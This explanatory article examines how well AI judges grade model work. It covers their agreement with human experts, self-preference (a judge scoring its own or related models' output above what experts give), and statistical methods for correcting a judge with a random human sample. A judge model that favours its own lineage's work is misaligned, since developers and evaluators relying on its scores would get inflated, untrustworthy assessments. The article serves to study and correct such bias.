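GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. But only three non-experts scored each set, and after an adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's lead on the biology answers shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. These results are a good reason to prefer an AI judge to non-experts, but Dev and colleagues still advise developers to check their judges against experts before using them.

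On the essays, the average distance is roughly 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 6. It doesn't show whether the errors go in both directions and so mostly cancel out over many essays.

The biology answers came from Mistral-7B, a small and now old model. The Remote Labor Index judge also matched human graders well on older agents, so RAND's error rates may not hold for a stronger model's answers.

### Self-preference

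Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to score its own work, or work by closely related models, higher than it deserves. One likely cause is that the judge and the author learned from the same data, so the judge favours familiar phrasing and misses errors it would also make. A model that has learned a false statement may both write it in a report and accept it when grading one. Removing the names doesn't solve this, and models are good at recognising AI writing without them.

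A judge that ranks its own work first isn't necessarily biased, because the work may be better. To find out, an organiser needs human scores for the same items:

self-preference = (judge's score − human score) for its own work − (judge's score − human score) for other models' work

If an AI judge gives its own reports an 8 and a rival's a 7, while blinded experts give both a 7, the judge's self-preference is one point. This is how far the judge scores its own reports above the experts' score, minus the same difference for the rival's reports, which removes the judge's general leniency.

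Patwardhan and colleagues found that GDPval's judge agreed less well with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and they connect this to self-preference. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, although some drop would be normal because good work is harder to tell from a professional's. On work by other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, the best in the test, the judge's agreement with experts came closer to the experts' agreement with each other. The agreement figures don't show which way the judge erred, so they are only indirect evidence that it favoured OpenAI's work.

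Self-preference can explain only a little of the Remote Labor Index result. The judge overestimated two models from different companies by similar amounts, GPT-5.5 by 11.7 points and Opus 4.8 by 10.4. A preference for either company's work would have produced a larger gap between the two overestimates.

An organiser can avoid the narrowest form of self-preference by choosing a judge from another company. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard did this in a 2026 study of peer review. They took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a service that pays its reviewers, and had Claude Opus write a review to match each one. GPT-5.5 then judged which review in each pair was better. Times Higher Education reports that GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review in 100% of the pairs. Three former journal editors ranked the reviews in ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred Claude's 87% of the time.

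If each editor ranked all ten pairs, 87% means 26 of 30 verdicts. Because the editors judged the same ten pairs, their verdicts provide less information than 30 independent ones. If they provide only as much as ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 97%. That is still decent evidence that the editors preferred the AI's reviews, but the size of the preference is very uncertain.

The judge picked the AI review every time, which adds little to this. It missed the cases in which the editors thought the human review was better. It would also have given the same result if it preferred AI writing in general, whichever company's model produced it.

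Musgrave, a reviewer for international relations journals, raises this problem in a critique that draws partly on a review by Claude Opus 5.5. Neither the editors nor the judge had the original papers, so they couldn't easily check whether a criticism was true. King and Worthington also didn't run a test to separate the form of a review from its substance. For example, they could have had an AI rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing their content. If the judge then preferred the rewrites, at least some of the 100% would reflect style.

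AI reviews did less well when scientists checked each criticism individually. *CMU Paper Reviewer* reports that, judged this way, a review by GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human review for 48.6% of papers, and the worst one for 73.4%. The checking can't account for all of the difference between the two studies, because they used different models and papers, and comparison with the best of several reviewers is a harder test. I would still give more weight to the scientists' verdicts, because the scientists judged whether the criticisms were correct.

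### Correcting a judge with a random human sample

The Remote Labor Index judge failed on new models because the organisers had tuned it on old ones. The remedy is to have people score a random sample of each new model's work and use it to correct the judge's average for that model:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + (human average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge scores 2,000 of the firm's AI reports and gives them an average of 7.4. Okafor and Lind give a random 100 of these reports an average of 6.1, while the judge's average for the same 100 is 7.2. The corrected average is 7.4 + (6.1 − 7.2), or 6.3.

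This requires no assumptions about the judge's error rates, because a random sample contains the judge's mistakes in about the same proportions as the full set. The graders shouldn't see the judge's scores, which could anchor their own. The firm also needs a separate sample of the analysts' reports, since the judge may score one group more leniently than the other. If Okafor and Lind received only the reports that the judge failed, the review would again be one-sided and inflate the pass rate.

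The corrected average can still be less precise than the human scores alone. If people scored a random 60 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects and the judge made the mistakes calculated above, the corrected pass rate would typically be off by 4.0 percentage points. The pass rate from the 60 human scores alone would typically be off by only 2.7. The judge makes so many mistakes that adding its verdicts at full weight makes the estimate less precise.

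The solution is to give the judge less weight:

corrected average = human average on the sample + w × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

When w is 1, this is the same as the earlier formula, and when w is 0, it leaves out the judge's scores. The best value of w is the slope of the line that predicts human scores from the judge's scores. For GPT-5.5, that is about 0.26, which would reduce the typical error to 2.5 points, slightly less than with human scores alone.

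How much human work the judge saves depends on r, the correlation between its scores and the human scores within one model's work. If the judge scores a very large number of items and the firm uses the best weight, the number of human scores needed falls by a factor of 1 − r²:

| Correlation between judge and human scores | Human scores needed to match 100 without a judge |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84 |
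| 0.7 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19 |

Under the same assumptions, the correlation for GPT-5.5's projects is only about 0.4, even though the judge scored 0.90 at ranking the models. A judge can be good at telling strong models from weak ones and still reduce the human grading needed by a sixth at most. The firm can estimate the correlation from its first batch of human scores, before deciding how many more it needs.

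The correction adjusts the judge's average to match the human graders' average, so it keeps any bias the graders share, such as a preference for longer work.
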